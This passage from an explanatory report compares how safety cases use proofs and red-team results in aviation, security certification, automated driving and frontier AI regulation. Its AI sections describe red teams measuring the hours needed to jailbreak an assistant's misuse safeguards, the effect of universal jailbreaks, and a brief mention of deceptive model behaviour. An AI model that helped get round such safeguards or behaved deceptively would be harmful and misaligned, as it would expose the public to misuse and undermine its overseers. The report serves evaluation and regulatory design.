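For the retest, Strigini and Povyakalo treat the repaired software as a new product with a new initial confidence. This is strict, but Littlewood and Strigini give a good reason for it. A bad fix can introduce a new fault of any severity. Developers should repeat the original attack and variations on it, run fresh representative trials, and let a red team that knows about the repair try again. If the repaired system has only passed a repeat of the original attack, the developers may have blocked one input and left the fault in place.

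### How AI safety cases use red-team results

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that any machine-learning model for a real-world task can be considered possibly perfect, because failures are too easy to find. If initial confidence in perfection is zero, trials without failures can't raise it. The possibly-perfect argument can still apply to simple software around a model, such as Moon and Varshney's framework. For the model itself, published outlines of AI safety cases rely largely on tests and red-teaming.

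Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company has to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. It does so in four steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team tries to get them answered, and the company records how many hours this takes.
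2. The company doesn't ban the testers' accounts, which would interrupt the test. It adds the time a banned user would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.
3. A mathematical model combines these hours with estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. It gives the expected harm compared with a world without the assistant.
4. The company releases the assistant only if the result is below the threshold. The red team keeps working after the release, and the company strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the forecast risk reaches the threshold.

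Suppose a harmful project needs 20 answers and the red team takes ten hours to extract each one. At that rate, an attacker would need 200 hours to get them all. If the answers would save only 150 hours of other work, the assistant isn't worth using.

Measuring effort is a sensible way to use red-teaming because the company doesn't have to assume that attacks are a random sample of ordinary use. But the estimate still requires that the testers be more capable on average than the novices, that the tested safeguards be no stronger than the released ones, and that the model behave the same way in tests as in use. The figures for novices' persistence come partly from expert opinion.

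The number of hours can also drop suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any request answered. Clymer and colleagues try to allow for this. Their company pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets and updates its safeguards daily. It also estimates how much harm could occur if the safeguards suddenly stopped working and it needed a month to respond.

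Feakins and colleagues object more generally that AI safety cases tend to treat a system as safe because its developer found no problems at release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights didn't crash. Their own example, which covers weapons-related knowledge and deceptive behaviour, includes evidence from development, release and later monitoring. The criticism is fair and partly applies to Clymer and colleagues' example, which covers what happens after release in detail but starts from a finished model.

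Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to attack the safety case itself as well as the AI system. These reviewers could ask, for example, whether the harmful requests are representative, a question that more jailbreak attempts would not answer.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) extends the approach to groups of AI agents, whose behaviour can depend on the rule that determines which of them bears a loss. It proposes testing each rule in the setting where it will operate and approving it only if the rates of collapse and exploitation stay below stated limits. Any change to the model, its instructions, the available resources or the rule requires new approval. Another organisation can reuse the procedure but has to repeat the tests with its own agents, because the original failure rates may not apply to them.

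## What regulators and standards ask for

Developers rarely make the final decision on whether a safety case is good enough. An outside authority or laboratory first examines the evidence for aircraft, certified security products and, in many countries, cars. The rules differ widely in how they treat proofs and attacks. The newest rules, which cover advanced AI, mostly leave that choice to the developer.

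### Aircraft software

The limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours applies to an aircraft's systems, not directly to their software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. It assigns no failure rate, which fits Butler and Finelli's conclusion that nobody could test for a rate that low.

DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, made it hard to get credit for a proof. According to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), much of the older guidance referred explicitly to tests, so an applicant with a proof had to persuade the authority to accept it as an alternative. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, now sets out when a proof counts. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must never report a property as true when it might be false. Developers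 must also describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of the input data.

Proofs can replace most unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. But unit tests also show how much of the code the testers have exercised, and a proof doesn't run any code. Developers who drop these tests therefore have to show four other things:

- The proofs cover each requirement completely.
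- The set of requirements is complete.
- Data flows only where the design intends.
- The program contains no code that serves no requirement.

Airbus and Dassault Aviation have shown that proofs and reviews together can meet these objectives, according to Military Embedded Systems. The reviews matter most for the second objective, because a proof can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

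Developers still have to test the compiled program on the type of computer used in the aircraft, since a proof covers only a model of that computer. These tests also help check the compiler. In SPARK, a programming language with built-in proof tools, programmers write the required properties into the code as "contracts". They can run the integration tests with the contracts active and then again without them. If the outputs match, compiling the contracts probably hasn't changed how the rest of the program works.

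Verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of a project, so companies have a good reason to replace tests. But NASA expected that DO-333 alone would not give them enough guidance, so it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples, published as *DO-333 Case Studies*.

DO-178C requires tests with abnormal inputs but not tests with attacks. A separate security standard, DO-356A, covers attacks. If a test contradicts a proof, the developer has to record the problem and then either fix it or convince the authority that it is acceptable.

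Machine learning fits this process badly because nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network back to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 and published a first set of proposed rules for comment in November 2025. The main American document is the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for developing such guidance. At the start of 2026, a company with a network like the ACAS Xu prototype therefore had no settled route to approval in either Europe or the United States.

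### Security products

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, requires both formal proofs and attack testing at its highest level, EAL7. The developer writes formal models of the security policy, the product's functions and its overall design, and proves that they agree. The standard doesn't require a proof of the code itself, such as seL4's. An independent laboratory then studies the design and source code and tries to break in.

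The laboratory scores how difficult each attack would be, rather than estimating how likely a successful attack is. It gives points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker needs. For example, an attack might score 15 points if it takes an expert (6) a month (4), using specialised equipment (4) and public information (0) on a product that is easy to get hold of (1). At the two highest levels, a product fails if any attack that works against it scores below 25, so this product would fail however good its proofs were. The laboratory lists harder attacks as remaining weaknesses, but they don't block the certificate.

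This is the clearest rule in any of these regimes for what happens when an attack contradicts a proof. Its drawback is that the certificate covers only one version of the product in a specified configuration.

### Road vehicles

Three voluntary standards describe how to argue that a self-driving car is safe. ISO 21448 deals with dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a person carrying a large box. Developers test the dangerous situations they know about and search for others until the remaining risk meets a target. The target can be a number, but the developer chooses and justifies it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to machine learning, including the choice of training data.

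UL 4600 sets out what a complete safety case should address. It has no pass mark, but it requires developers to keep checking their claims after release, using measurements with set thresholds. For example, a developer might claim that the car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s² less than once every 10,000 hours. If the fleet records it once every 1,000 hours, the claim is false even if nobody has crashed, and the developer has to revise the safety case. All three standards call for testing in difficult conditions, but they leave deliberate attacks mainly to cybersecurity standards.

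Binding rules are now following the same approach. Gardner (2026) reports in *UN automated driving regulation* that a United Nations forum adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026. A companion text, Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object by the end of January 2027.

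The manufacturer's safety case is central to both. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global regulation required a safety case in which manufacturers define their safety objectives, identify the hazards, explain how they have reduced them, and show that they have tested the system enough for its intended use. They also had to state the operating conditions, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. The evidence had to show that the car is free from "unreasonable risk", and Gardner adds that the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

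The draft contained no numerical performance limits, but it required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which is close to what Mobileye's proof guarantees. A manufacturer could submit such a proof but would still need simulations, track tests and real-road data, because the regulation treats no single method as sufficient. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the rules also exclude systems that keep learning and changing on the road. This limit is sensible because any proof or test would apply only to the version before the change.

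Manufacturers do most of the testing. Authorities assess whether the tests and simulators are credible, and can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Countries were still discussing the details in April 2026. *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle-rules tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a European Commission proposal on the authority's own "confirmatory" tests. The assessor would choose scenarios with the safety case in mind, and could test the car inside its operating conditions, at their edge or outside them. In another proposal listed there, the standards body SAE suggested that assessors could name situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and request evidence about them. Both proposals would bring official testing closer to red-teaming, but neither would require an adversary who adapts to the car's behaviour.

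Before approval, the authority can demand more evidence if a failure contradicts the safety case. After approval, the manufacturer must investigate and report safety-related events and update its list of hazards. The rules are still being developed. GlobalAutoRegs lists an October 2026 paper in which Japan asks how to regulate cars driven by a single neural network, because investigators may be unable to tell why such a car crashed.

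The EU comes closest to setting a numerical limit. The original version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggested an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation for fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, demonstrating the suggested rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. No company can drive that far before launch, so manufacturers also have to rely on other evidence.

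American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and has invited comments until July 2027. One proposed chapter covers safety cases. Others cover work zones, remote assistance and emergency responders, all three of which were involved in Waymo's recent failures.

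### Frontier AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Companies can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, leave a safety margin, and estimate the risk in numbers or words. They normally also have to bring in independent evaluators, but the code allows exceptions, such as when a company can't find qualified ones.

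California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar state laws on frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three require developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The framework describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the developer decides which tests to run and what results are acceptable.

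Illinois will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* explains that audits under SB 315 verify compliance with the developer's own framework. If a framework promises 50 hours of red-teaming, an auditor can confirm that the company did 50 hours, but the audit does not address whether 50 hours is enough. That question is closer to the one METR asked when it reviewed the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report. The law is therefore a smaller step than Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests when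 it describes a move from transparency to verification.

The White House accord of September 2026 gives auditors a better question to answer, which is whether a company's controls work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight that companies agree to. They set up internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team checks those controls. An outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members oversees the process. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

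Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. No date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| | Numerical risk limit | Adversarial testing | If evidence contradicts a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
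| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies set their own criteria, which need not be numerical | Required | The company reassesses the risk and updates its report to the EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 | None | Left to the company | No set procedure, but the law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Left to the company | No set procedure, but companies report critical incidents within 72 hours |
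| Illinois SB 315 | None | Left to the company | Auditors report departures from the company's framework, and the state can impose fines |
| White House accord | None | Left to companies and auditors | The internal team and board committee make sure the company fixes the problem |

The federal government also has a voluntary process for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that only a select group of companies would see the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the process includes a numerical limit or how the government would treat conflicting results.

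### The argument over numerical limits

Setting a numerical limit requires someone to state how much risk is acceptable. If the rule only says "free from unreasonable risk," one manufacturer can aim for a death rate ten times higher than another's while both claim to comply. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to have a say in deciding the acceptable level, and people can debate a number more easily than the word "unreasonable."

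A numerical limit also makes it possible to prove a developer wrong, because test results can contradict it more directly than they can contradict a word like "reasonable". For example, if the law allows one failure in 10,000 uses, two failures in 1,000 representative trials are strong evidence of a violation.

The main objection is false precision. Suppose a company estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe by multiplying three figures: the chance that someone attempts an attack, the chance that the AI gives useful help, and the chance that the attack succeeds. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. An estimate of one in ten million would appear well within a limit of one in a million, but the true risk could be 2.7 in a million. The company also has an incentive to choose the lower end of each range.

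A limit can also push developers to work on whatever they can prove. If the law rewarded certificates, a malware detector company might spend its money raising a certified radius from 137 bytes to 200 instead of stopping the common attacks that change thousands of bytes.

Numerical limits make the most sense for events that are common enough to count. A regulator could limit how often a self-driving car illegally passes a stopped school bus, per bus encountered, and check the rate within weeks. For catastrophes that have never happened, a single mandatory figure would mostly reflect how optimistic the estimators were. Regulators would learn more by asking for a range, the assumptions behind it, and which of those assumptions would change the result most. Aviation has long combined a numerical limit for systems with a list of required work for software.

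### The argument over required red-teaming

Red teams can find dangers that the developer's specification leaves out, as the HACMS team did with the ground vehicle's braking. A numerical limit on specification violations would not have exposed that omission. Mandatory red-teaming also ensures that someone looks for such dangers even when the developer would prefer not to know.

But a law that requires red-teaming doesn't ensure that the red team is good. In the earlier example, a team that found 60% of the planted flaws and no real ones raised confidence in a proof from 90% to about 96%. A team that found only 10% of the planted flaws and no real ones would raise it to just 91%. In either case, the developer could truthfully report that a red team had found no real flaws. The developer usually chooses and pays the testers, so it may prefer to hire the weaker team.

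Red-teaming also has no natural stopping point. A fixed number of hours is easy to enforce, but it gives the developer a reason to slow the testers down until time runs out. The Common Criteria's system of scoring attacks by difficulty is better, because the laboratory keeps looking until it has considered every kind of attack below the required score. It works less well for language models, because when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, an attack's score can immediately fall from 25 to almost nothing.

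These are reasons to regulate how companies do red-teaming rather than make it optional. Regulators can require testers to look for a sample of planted flaws, publish the share they find, and continue testing after release. They can also let the authority choose the team while the developer pays. Small developers would find this expensive, so it makes sense to start with the large companies that the Illinois audits already cover.

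### Duties that existing rules suggest

Regulators could adopt several useful duties without first settling the argument about numbers. Most of them already exist in some form in at least one industry:

- Publish what a guarantee assumes. DO-333 already makes developers justify their assumptions to the authority, and the UN rules make manufacturers describe their operating conditions. If a car company published its assumed braking limits, road researchers could check them. Companies may need to withhold details that would help attackers, but the authority and the testers should still see them.
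- Give testers the proof, the list of assumptions and enough access to attack each one. Common Criteria laboratories see the design and source code. Illinois's law also includes rules on auditors' access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.
- Describe the red-teaming in enough detail to judge it. A report should give the testers' skills, access and hours, and say what would have counted as a failure.
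- Report counterexamples even when nobody is hurt. Incident rules often depend on harm or a serious near miss, so a laboratory test that disproves a published guarantee might not count. The developer should tell the regulator within days, and publish the details once users have had time to install a fix.
- Withdraw or correct a claim while investigating a contradiction. California's ban on misleading statements points in this direction, but a company can still argue that it made the statement in good faith. A specific duty to correct the claim would leave less room for dispute.
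- Repeat the relevant proofs and tests after a change. A Common Criteria certificate doesn't automatically carry over to a new version. For a car or AI model that changes every few weeks, the developer could instead list which claims each update affects and retest those before release.

Companies that comply with the duty to report counterexamples need some protection. A developer that hires a strong red team will have more failures to report than one that hires a weak team, and so may look less safe. Regulators should therefore penalise a company for hiding a counterexample or failing to fix it, but not for finding one.
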